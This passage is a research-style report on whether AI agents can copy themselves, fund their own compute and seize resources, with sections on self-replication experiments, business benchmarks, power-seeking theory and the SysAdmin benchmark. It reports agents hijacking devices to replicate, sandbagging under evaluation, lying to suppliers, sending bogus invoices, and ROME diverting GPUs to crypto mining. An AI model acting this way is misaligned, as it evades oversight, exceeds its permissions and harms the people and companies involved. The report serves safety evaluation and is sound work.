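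Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". Nolan quotes him objecting that the researchers' own software launched the program, that they explicitly told it to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The objection to the instruction is weak, since capability evaluations tell an agent to try, and a malicious person could give it the same instruction. The missing login is a serious limitation because it effectively sets the chance of getting into each device to 100 percent, when the real chance for a well-secured device could be close to zero.

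According to Saxton, Zhou and Freeman described the results as an upper bound and wrote that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They expected the number of copies to double over days rather than minutes. If it doubled every three days and the program never ran out of targets, one infected device would still become about a thousand in a month. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's concern that defenders would have no central point from which to shut down such a program.

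### Buying a machine instead of taking one over

In both 2026 experiments, the agent takes hardware without permission, so they provide no direct evidence that an agent could pass an identity check, pay a cloud company or renew a rental. In Palisade's chain across four countries, the researchers had arranged the cloud machines themselves.

Palisade's figures for installing a model are still useful, because an agent that rents a server also has to install its software. In runs that had gained full control of the target, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of 35 (83 percent) and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 28 (57 percent). An agent that rents its server might do better, since it can choose a machine with enough memory and receives a valid login.

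Renting a server is convenient, but it costs money. Air and colleagues estimate that the single GPU Qwen3.6-27B needs rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy would cost $24 to $48 a day. Whether an agent could earn that much is a separate question. The cloud company also has a payment record and can switch the machine off. Copies on rented servers would therefore have a central shut-off point at each provider, unlike copies on hijacked TV boxes.

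An agent inside an AI company might not need to buy or break into a machine. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR concluded in 2026 that models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside AI companies.

Persistence is the least tested part of all these routes. A Palisade run counted as a success as soon as the copy answered a request, so the agent did not have to survive a restart, a rejected payment or an administrator trying to remove it. The 2023 pilot included a task in which the agent had to set itself to restart after its machine rebooted, but a reboot is one of the milder interruptions. For rented compute, a better test would run for several weeks. Evaluators could interrupt the machine, let the prepaid balance run out and suspend the account, then record which of these the agent recovered from and at what cost. They should also record whether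 it used only the recovery options they authorised.

### What simulated shops and banks leave out

An evaluator can build an imitation shop, bank or identity check and have an agent make purchases with pretend money. This is safe, and every model gets the same test. But the imitation contains only the obstacles its designers thought of.

The way real services behave over time is the hardest thing to simulate. A simulated bank might accept an application in seconds and record a pass, but a real bank can accept the same application and freeze the money a week later, once it has compared the account's behaviour with that of other customers. Real sellers also run out of stock, change their prices and let suspicious orders through while they investigate. An agent could therefore pass every simulated check and still lose its server before the end of the month.

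Simulations can also make a task too hard. In the real world, an agent rejected by one seller can try dozens of others, but a simulation may include only one. Faults in the test software can block an agent too. During the ARC Evals pilot, an overseer had to scroll a web page by hand because a bug in the browsing tool prevented the agent from typing.

In the pilot, the agents often failed to create accounts with online services, so the researchers supplied the login details for most tasks. This let them test later steps that the agents would otherwise have seldom reached, but it also removed a difficult step from those tasks. Any estimate of replication that combines the later results has to include account creation as well.

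A model may also recognise that a test environment is an imitation. A simulated bank with only one customer and no history, for example, might be fairly easy to identify as fake. The model might then deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that models can do this when told to. Its researchers used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming without being told to. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being evaluated and behaved differently.

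### The case for and against live tests

A live test, in which an agent spends real money with real companies, would include the delays and fraud checks that a simulation misses. It can be cheap, because $100 rents one H100 GPU for about 36 hours at the transaction price given earlier. That is long enough to see whether an agent can order a machine, install a model and keep it working overnight. There is some precedent for live tests. The ARC Evals pilot used real Amazon accounts, and in 2025 Anthropic let Claude manage a small automated shop in its office for about a month.

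The strongest argument against live tests is that they involve people who have not agreed to take part. If an agent gives a bank false information, the bank's staff have to deal with a real fraudulent application, and the evaluator may have broken the law. A successful replication test could also leave a working copy of the agent on a machine the evaluators don't control.

Simulated tests can cause the same harm if they aren't isolated from real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told its models they were in a simulated environment without internet access. The environment was actually connected because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The models also lacked some of the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. Evaluators who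 plan a live test at least know that the agent can reach real companies, and they can warn those companies.

Tests on real cloud services are also hard to repeat. The UK AI Security Institute usually runs each task ten times per model. Ten real account applications from the same evaluator would soon look suspicious, and the later ones would not be independent of the earlier ones. Cloud companies change their checks without notice, so a score might rise the next year only because a form had become easier.

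These objections apply mainly to identity checks and to copying onto machines outside the evaluator's control, and are much weaker for ordinary purchases. An evaluator could open an account in its own name, tell the provider about the test, deposit a fixed sum and let the agent rent and maintain a server. The evaluator could keep simulating the identity check unless a bank or cloud company agreed to test its real system. This test would not measure how likely the agent is to succeed in opening an account, but it would produce evidence about renewal and persistence, where existing evidence is thinnest.

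### How safety frameworks treat replication

Some AI developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and what the developer will do if a model reaches them. These frameworks determine whether a high score on a replication test has any consequences. Two of the best-known frameworks have given replication less weight over time, according to the May 2026 summary by Air and colleagues.

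Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter level of security and deployment safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that does not by itself require those safeguards. Version 3.0, from 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 capability thresholds. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, moved replication from the tracked capabilities to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

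There is a reasonable case for this change. A model that copies itself does no damage until the copies do something, and a developer can set separate limits for harmful abilities such as hacking. A closed model also has to get hold of its own weights before it can copy itself, which good security might prevent. But the second argument holds only if nobody leaks or steals the weights, an assumption ARC Evals rejected in 2023. Securing the weights also doesn't stop a closed model from installing an open-weight one, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's tests.

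Anthropic and OpenAI reduced the role of replication in their frameworks while measured capability was rising sharply. By Air and colleagues' account of the rules, matching Opus 4.6's 81 percent would not by itself trigger ASL-3 for a new Claude model or delay the release of a new GPT model.

If a developer wanted to restore a threshold, it would have to decide whether to measure separate steps or the complete sequence. By summer 2025, two models had passed 50 percent on the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations of separate steps. On Palisade's complete sequence, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, both released by that August, scored 6 and 0 percent, and no model that Air and colleagues tested passed 50 percent until Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A threshold based on separate steps would have given the developer at least five months' more warning, but it would also have imposed safeguards on models that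 almost always failed to complete the sequence.

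## Can an agent earn enough to pay for its own compute?

A copy of an agent on a rented server keeps running only while someone pays the bill. The replication tests in the previous section ended before any bill arrived. Evaluators have separately tested whether agents can earn money, mostly by giving them a small business to run.

### A break-even model

Let r be what one copy earns in a month after business expenses such as stock and advertising, and let c be the monthly cost of running it. The copy sustains itself if r is at least c. If starting another copy costs s, and every copy spends all its profit on new copies, the number of copies grows at a monthly rate of

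g = (r − c) / s

At $2 per GPU-hour, a server with eight GPUs costs $11,680 for a month of 730 hours. Suppose a copy of the agent earns $14,000 a month, and each new copy needs a month's rent in reserve while it looks for customers. Then the monthly growth rate, g, is about 20 percent, and the number of copies doubles in just under four months. But at the $2.74 transaction price given earlier, the rent is about $16,000, and the same copy loses about $2,000 a month.

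A copy that loses money can still run on savings. If it has M dollars, spends c dollars a month and earns r dollars a month, it lasts M/(c − r) months.

The formula assumes that r stays the same however many copies there are, which is unlikely if they compete for the same customers. If those customers can pay $1 million a month in total, they can support only about 85 copies at $11,680 each. The assumption matters most when s is small. If a cloud company bills by the hour and asks for no deposit, an agent might be able to start a copy for $16. The formula would then predict 145 new copies a month from each existing one, but the copies would run out of customers or available servers long before that.

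Sharing a server lowers an agent's costs much more than negotiating a lower rent. A server loads a model's weights once and can then work on many conversations at once. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, the larger open-weight model in Palisade's tests, take up about 119. If each copy needs 10 gigabytes for the text it is working on, about 50 copies fit, and each one's share of the rent falls from $11,680 to $234. Adding a copy costs almost nothing until the server is full, when the next copy requires another server.

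Running 50 copies of an agent on one machine saves money only if the copies have separate work to do. Fifty copies waiting for the same ten customers earn no more than ten would. The copies also run more slowly when they are all busy, and the cloud company can stop all 50 by switching off the machine.

An agent that buys model access by the token has different costs, which depend on how many tokens it uses. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists both models at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a test described below, seven agents used a total of 274 million input tokens and 7.2 million output tokens in 72 hours. At eWeek's prices, each agent would cost about $4,500 a month. A less active agent is much cheaper. Fuller's *The real cost of running Claude Code as an autonomous agent* puts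 the overheads of one agent, limited to 60,000 tokens a day, at about £69 a month.

| Set-up | Running cost per copy per month |
|---|---|
| Eight-GPU server at $2.74 per GPU-hour | $16,000 |
| Eight-GPU server at $2 per GPU-hour | $11,680 |
| The $2 server, shared by 50 copies | $234 |
| Tokens at eWeek's prices, used at the rate in Bottleneck Labs' test | about $4,500 |
| Light token use (Fuller) | about £69 |

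An agent that buys tokens from a model provider pays nothing while it is idle, and starting another copy may only require opening another session. But the agent depends on the provider, which can close its account, and it never holds a copy of the weights.

### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs, is the best-known test of whether an agent can run a business. A model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee to keep it in place. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

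GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also gives what some models cost to run, so their earnings can be compared with c:

| Model | Final balance | Gain per simulated month | Model fees per simulated month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,251 | $68 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $1,161 | $9 |
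| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $728 | $40 |

By this measure, all three earn at least 18 times what their tokens cost, and GPT-6 Sol earns 134 times its token cost. An agent on a rented server would do far worse. A simulated year takes only as long as the model needs to work through it, but in a real year the agent would also pay rent for the nights it spends waiting for deliveries. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which an agent could install on its own server, finished with $8,314, a gain of about $651 a month. To cover the monthly rent of $11,680, 18 copies would have to share the server, each running its own vending machine.

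Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy for running a vending machine could make about $63,000 a year. That is roughly $5,200 a month, less than half the server's rent.

Andon Labs has also measured how competition affects earnings. In Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 ran vending machines at the same location. Their final balances totaled $26,554, compared with $34,200 when each had a location to itself, so r fell by more than a fifth with only three agents competing.

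Some of the simulated income would be hard to keep in a real market. Andon Labs found that all three of these models lied to suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A real supplier could stop trading with the agent or sue the person or company it acts for. But Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score, never lied, so dishonesty doesn't explain that score.

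### Project Vend and other real shops

The office shop mentioned earlier was a real version of this test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) and lost money. Anthropic reports that the model sold goods below cost, missed chances to make a profit and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic also reports that employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

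The second phase went better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the project used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, expanded to New York and London, and became profitable, with few loss-making weeks. The project introduced the stronger models together with a more complex software set-up, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

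The seven AI-run vending machines in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had customers in the building from the first day, but their sales totaled only a little over $14,000. Even if the stock had been free, that would have paid to rent one eight-GPU server for about five weeks at $2 per GPU-hour.

Customers can bankrupt an agent by manipulating it. Futurism describes a kiosk in a newspaper's office whose AI managers started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the newspaper's reporters had manipulated the agent into giving away its whole inventory.

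### Starting a business from nothing

In two live tests in 2026, agents had to find their own customers, and they did much worse than in the vending simulation.

Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents a computer, a bank account with $300, an email address and a way to take payments, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Several offered freelance work, such as fixing landing pages (GPT-5.6 Sol), rewriting CVs (Grok 4.5) and auditing code (Qwen 3.8). Together the agents attracted 11 genuine visitors to their sites and earned nothing from customers. They spent about $360 of their starting money, and the researchers paid about $2,800 for their model access. Almost all of the agents chose to sleep for most of the three days, which reduced token costs but didn't help them find customers.

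Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* used newer models and more money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required each business to sell something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

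| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | −$256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models, so r in the break-even model was negative. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. Claude Fable 5.2 found buyers for same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, but it spent more on advertising than it earned from sales.

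A test lasting several months would be fairer, because few human businesses make a profit in their first three days and some of the spending may have gone on things that would have stayed useful in a longer run. The contrast with the vending simulation is still informative, because GPT-6 Astra has the top score in that simulation, where customers come to the machine, but its successor made no sales when it had to find customers itself.

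### Managing a compute budget

To pay for its own compute, an agent has to spend money sensibly as well as earn it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions from two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model access and a separate allowance for GPUs, and could check its spending and remaining time at any point. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

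The two agents in the main experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.8. One used just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40 percent, although the researchers had encouraged them to spend the rest. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing tool had rejected the paper again. The human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

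Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the opposite mistake by spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try out hypotheses, so little remained for testing the best one properly or writing the paper. At that pace, the agent would cost more than $40,000 a month, well above the rent of an eight-GPU server.

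The agents had much less trouble operating the hardware. They used hundreds of GPU-hours, and one diagnosed and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. They were worse at judging how much work they could do with a given amount of time and money. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models underestimate what an agent can do in a few hours because they learn from human records. With so few runs, the study cannot show how common either mistake is, but the researchers point to a similar one on another benchmark, PostTrainBench, where a person had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

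The unspent money could have paid for improvements to a rejected paper, though leaving it unspent would have been harmless if there were no good ideas left to fund. Overspending is more dangerous for a self-funding agent because it can end the run before any income arrives.

Keeping accurate accounts is also hard. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), each of 16 research agents had a $280 spending limit, which was the main constraint on 12 of them. In an early trial, 59 percent of the cost came from cache reads, which are charges for reusing text the model has already processed. The researchers' first method of counting compute missed more than half of it. An agent that made a similar error could record a profit while losing money.

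*BAGEN* (2026) is a benchmark that tests agents' budget awareness in four environments. Three limit the tokens an agent may use, and the fourth is a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and stock. A self-funding agent has to manage its token use and its business budget together, because every hour of compute it spends planning a sale reduces the profit from that sale.

### signal_v1

Some hobbyists have asked agents to fund themselves. In March 2026, an agent called signal_v1 began publishing first-person accounts of its attempt. In *I am an autonomous AI agent*, it says that it runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with $500 and a single directive to gather resources towards a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer on which it could run a model locally. It had to record each expense before making it, and to stop spending and consult its human director if the balance fell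 to $50.

The AI agent signal_v1 made a set of 15 ready-written commands for software developers and put it on sale for $14. By the next day it had three such products and had changed the pricing to let buyers pay whatever they liked, including nothing. In *I am an autonomous AI agent. Session 2*, signal_v1 reports 160 visits to its first article and one download, by someone in Sweden who paid nothing and gave the product five stars.

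Its accounts at that point were:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Claude subscription, one month | $20 |
| Internet | $27 |
| Two days of human help at $15 | $30 |
| Total spent | $77 |
| Revenue | $0 |
| Remaining | $423 |

Four sales a month at $14 would have covered the subscription and the internet. Human help could have been the largest expense, because one day of it cost more than one sale brought in. The stopping point had risen to $100 by then, which left $323 to spend. If the agent had needed a person every day, the $323 would have lasted about three weeks.

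The plan to buy a computer also made little financial sense. signal_v1 wrote that every model call used some of its budget, but its $20-a-month subscription covered all of them. A $900 Mac Mini would have taken 45 months to pay for itself, and its 16 gigabytes of memory could only hold a model much smaller than Claude. signal_v1 (2026) had published no third instalment by mid-May.

A longer attempt did slightly better. Another agent's post on Indie Hackers, also titled *I am an autonomous AI agent*, reports two sales and $54 in ten weeks, or about $23 a month. That is enough for a Claude subscription like signal_v1's, but not for the internet connection as well.

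These accounts come from the projects themselves, and people who fail may never write about it. Successful projects have a strong reason to publish, so the small sums in these accounts suggest that success was rare among hobby projects in early 2026.

### Are earnings the binding constraint?

For an agent that rents its hardware and earns its money honestly, the evidence suggests that earnings are the binding constraint, meaning that no other improvement would make a difference until the agent could earn more. Agents can order a server, install a model on it and keep it working, but in both live tests they spent more on their businesses than they took in. This is much weaker evidence about agents that get money or machines in some other way.

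An agent that takes over other people's hardware, as in the Palisade and Anthropic experiments, pays no rent, so c is close to zero and it may not need to earn anything. What limits it instead is how quickly defenders remove its copies. If they shut down a fraction d of the copies each month, the growth rate becomes

g = (r − c) / s − d

Removal also affects copies on rented compute, and if cloud companies shut down a quarter of them each month, the 20 percent growth in the earlier example becomes a 5 percent decline. Stealing compute removes the need for income but gives defenders more reason to raise the removal rate d.

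An agent that stole $1 million could rent ten eight-GPU servers for about eight and a half months at $2 per GPU-hour, even if the copies running on them earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs' test shows that agents may try to get money improperly without being told to. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Full payment would have covered a month's rent on one server. The researchers cancelled the invoices when people began to complain about the agent's messages, so nobody knows how many would have paid.

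Donations are a more realistic source of money for a single agent. A hobbyist can afford £69 a month, and signal_v1's $500 was in effect a donation. An agent's story may also attract money that its products wouldn't. According to the full title of an Indie Hackers post, *I gave my AI agent $50*, the agent succeeded in buying its own computer, and one reader credited the agent's "$880 sprint" partly to a clear narrative. This appeal probably weakens once thousands of agents make it. Donations can keep an agent running as long as the donor is willing, but without profit each extra copy needs another donation.

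Falling prices are only a limited help. MINT Research reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80 percent and another by 20 percent. GPT-6 Sol now scores 93 percent as high as GPT-6 Astra on Vending-Bench at about an eighth of the cost. But GPU rents rose during 2026. Cheaper tokens also help an agent's competitors and let its customers do more of the work themselves, so r may fall along with c. In Make Me a Million-Bench, even free compute would not have made any of the 15 businesses profitable.

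Better selling could make more difference. Faisal reports that all the sales came through Google Ads, where 1.7 percent of clicks on Claude Fable 5.2's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640 instead of $698. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, Fable's five businesses would have lost a combined $70 or so instead of $1,013, before paying for compute.

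## Do agents take more resources than their task needs?

The agents in the business tests looked for money because somebody told them to. A separate question is whether an agent that already has enough for its task will keep collecting compute, money or access. There is a theoretical argument for expecting that it will, and some evidence on this has appeared since 2025.

### The instrumental argument

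A resource has instrumental value when it is useful for getting something else. The argument that agents will seek such resources has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent chooses the plan that serves its goal best.
2. With more resources, it can still carry out every plan it could before, and some new ones.
3. The best plan in a larger set is at least as good as the best plan in a smaller set inside it.
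4. Therefore, if acquiring resources costs nothing, an agent never loses by acquiring more.

Premise 3 is simple mathematics. Let A be the plans an agent can carry out now, B the larger set it would have with more resources, and V(x) how well plan x serves its goal. Then, because B contains everything in A,

max V(x) over B ≥ max V(x) over A

The inequality allows the two sides to be equal. An agent whose job needs one server may do exactly as well with ten, in which case the argument gives it no reason to rent the other nine and no reason to refrain. To predict that an agent will take more, one has to show that the extra resources improve its best plan by some amount G, and that G exceeds what they cost:

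G > c + qL + s

Here c is the price, q is the chance that somebody notices and objects, L is what the agent would then lose, and s is the damage that side effects do to its goal.

Suppose a job is worth $1,000, and a second server would make it worth $1,100 by finishing it sooner. Renting that server for a day costs $526, so the agent should do without it. An idle server in the next department would be free, but if there is a 10 percent chance that an administrator notices and cancels the whole job, the expected loss is $110, which is more than the $100 gain.

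These costs restrain an agent only if its goal includes them. An agent that cares only about finishing jobs treats c as zero, even while its principal pays $526 a day. Similarly, s includes the delay to another team's work only if the agent has some reason to care about that team. A principal who rewards only completion therefore removes most of the right-hand side.

The other premises can fail too. Real agents don't reliably find the best plan, and ten servers take more managing than one. Extra resources can even rule out some plans, for example if a larger budget brings a slower approval process. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accordingly write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources could acquire instrumental value for a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but that this doesn't imply every capable AI must seek power.

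### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a formal version of this argument for idealised agents. The agents act in Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of states. In each state, the agent picks an action, which determines where it is likely to go next, and a reward function assigns points to the states. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as many points as possible over time. A state's power is roughly the best score an agent can earn from it, averaged over many possible reward functions.

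*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the central theorem. If the futures open to an agent in state s contain a copy of the futures open to it in state s′, then s has at least as much power as s′ on most reward functions. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, if you consider every way of rearranging which states carry which rewards, s has more power than s′ in at least as many arrangements as s′ has more power than s.

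*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) describes a toy world where an agent can end up permanently in any of four states. Going up leads to one of them, a dead end, and going left or right leads to the other three. If the rewards are shuffled at random, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so avoiding the dead end is optimal at least three times in four. The original theorem guaranteed only that it would be optimal at least half the time. In a world with far more end states, the dead end could be best for as few as one in a million reward functions.

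The theorem covers optimal policies, and no trained language model has one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defends optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents" and deals with learned policies separately. "Most" is also a count over all arrangements of rewards, weighted equally, including ones that no developer would ever train on, so it is not the probability that a particular agent hoards servers.

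Part of the theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. A one-off loss from acquiring resources doesn't affect that average, because it is spread over endlessly many steps. An agent with only an afternoon's work may never recover the loss. The theorem is a good reason to test whether agents acquire more than they need, but the size of any excess has to be measured.

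### Fixing the minimum

To measure excess acquisition, an evaluator sets the minimum compute and electricity the task requires and subtracts it from the amount the agent took, as recorded in bills and logs. People can dispute the minimum because it is sensible to buy some spare capacity.

Suppose a website needs four working servers, and each server works 99 percent of the time, with failures independent of one another.

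| Servers rented | Chance that at least four work | Expected shortfall per month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.06% | 28.8 hours |
| 5 | 99.90% | 43 minutes |
| 6 | 99.998% | 51 seconds |

An evaluator who sets the minimum at four servers will find that an agent renting five has taken 25 percent too much. Most engineers running an online shop would call the fifth server a prudent spare and think it reckless to run only four. For an internal notice board, the fifth might be a waste. If these were the eight-GPU servers priced earlier, each spare would cost about $16,000 a month.

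The minimum a task needs depends on a reliability target, which the person setting the task often leaves out. An evaluator can write the target into the instructions ("no more than an hour of shortfall a month") or report the excess against several targets. Comparing an agent's booking with what a competent person would have booked on the same information is also fairer than comparing it with what the job turned out to need. If a job could take six to ten hours, for example, booking ten is reasonable even if the job finishes in six.

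Evaluations need to report shortfalls separately from excesses. If one run takes five servers too many and another takes five too few, the average excess is zero, although both runs went wrong. An agent can also take more than it needs by accident while doing exactly what it was asked, so a measured excess does not by itself show a tendency to gather resources.

### The SysAdmin benchmark

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) presents a benchmark that puts AI models in charge of a Linux computer inside an isolated container and tests them for power-seeking. The paper defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires.

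Each run had ten maintenance tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. One task was to find and stop the process using the most processor time. The researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete without overstepping but where overstepping might look useful.

They then varied whether they told the agent that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests, and whether they told it that they would review its work for shortcuts. This gave four conditions, none with an instruction to acquire anything. Seven models each did ten runs of ten tasks in each condition, for 2,800 tasks in total.

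An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the transcripts and scored them on five dimensions: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment. It flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82 percent.

| Condition | Flagged | Equivalent, out of 700 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 2.00% | 14 |
| Termination threat only | 1.00% | 7 |
| Review notice only | 2.14% | 15 |
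| Both | 2.14% | 15 |

The threat on its own halved the rate, though a difference of seven tasks could easily be due to chance. If agents gathered power to survive, the threat should have raised the rate.

The results by model are harder to interpret. The middle column of the next table gives an estimate of how often each model sought power, corrected for the judge's errors. The right column gives each model's average score for resource acquisition, which the researchers did not correct or break down by condition.

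| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Resource acquisition, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.28% | 3.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest overall rate, but little of that rate involves resources. The model could see the names of its upcoming tasks, and it often started on them without being asked or made up assignments. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination.

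GPT-5-mini shows the opposite pattern. It accounts for about 60 percent of the resource acquisition the judge scored, yet almost none of its work counts as power-seeking overall. Presumably the judge gave it many low scores for minor surpluses, but we can't confirm that from the published averages.

Across all seven models, the average score for resource acquisition was 0.87 percent. This figure does not apply directly to an agent with a payment card, because the category includes scanning networks and collecting unnecessary data as well as diverting compute, and none of the tasks the researchers describe gives the agent a budget or a cloud account. The researchers also report judges' scores rather than the dollars or GPU-hours a principal would want to know.

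To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers ran a positive control in which they explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, go beyond its tasks and ignore attempts to terminate it. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, and human reviewers agreed. This is good evidence that the judge catches blatant cases, but weaker evidence that it would catch an agent that quietly takes a little more than it needs. Even in the control, the average resource-acquisition score was only 7.4 percent, twice GPT-5-mini's, so a score of a few percent is less reassuring than it looks.

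Tests with short tasks may also miss power-seeking. The rate of power-seeking was 1.0 percent when a model took five turns or fewer and 8.7 percent when it took 16 to 20. The pattern held when the researchers compared attempts at the same task. Grok 4 Fast showed the least power-seeking, partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues gave six days and $3,000 had far more time to run into obstacles.

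### Correcting for the judge's errors

Any judge will flag some innocent transcripts and miss some guilty ones. Its specificity is the share of innocent transcripts that it clears, and its sensitivity is the share of guilty ones that it flags. The flagged rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Azarm and colleagues used:

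true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8 percent of transcripts as showing an agent take more resources than its task needed. Corrected for the judge's errors, the estimated rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5 percent. Out of 1,000 transcripts, about 35 would show an agent taking too much. The judge would flag about 32 of those and about 48 of the other 965, so most of its flags would be wrong despite its high specificity.

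When the behaviour is rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. In this example, raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.97 increases the estimate from 3.5 to 5.7 percent, and lowering it to 0.92 reduces the estimate to zero. Lowering sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 only increases the estimate from 3.5 to 4.0 percent.

In SysAdmin, two human annotators reviewed all 51 flagged transcripts and confirmed 40. This lowered the overall rate from 1.82 to 1.43 percent and implied that the flagging had a specificity of 0.996.

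The sensitivity figure is less certain. Azarm and colleagues set it at 1, meaning that the judge missed no cases. They checked a random sample of 51 unflagged transcripts, then some more, and agreed with the judge every time, so they assumed that the judge was also right about the rest of the 2,749. But a clean sample of 51 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5.7 percent among unflagged transcripts. At that upper limit, the judge would have missed 157 cases, and the true rate would be 7 percent. The extra checks narrow this range, but the researchers do not report how many more transcripts they checked.

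### The ROME case

In December 2025, an Alibaba-affiliated team published *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical paper about an agent model called ROME. ROME is fairly small, with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at any time. The paper describes an incident that few outsiders noticed until March 2026. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the passage spread after the founder of another AI company posted it on X.

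The team learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. These included attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. Mining earns coins by doing calculations for a cryptocurrency network, so it turns compute into money.

The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. When the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the relevant actions. According to the team, the agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining and, in one instance, had opened an unauthorised connection to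 an outside machine.

None of the task instructions mentioned mining, and the tasks did not require it, so every GPU-hour used for mining was excess and cannot be defended as spare capacity. But the team does not report how many GPU-hours the mining used, how many episodes involved it, or whether it earned anything.

It is unclear which model was responsible. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that led to success. But the team describes the behaviour in a section on preparing training data, and says it made the discovery while generating example runs. Elsewhere, it says it used stronger models, including Claude and a larger Qwen model, to produce some of its examples.

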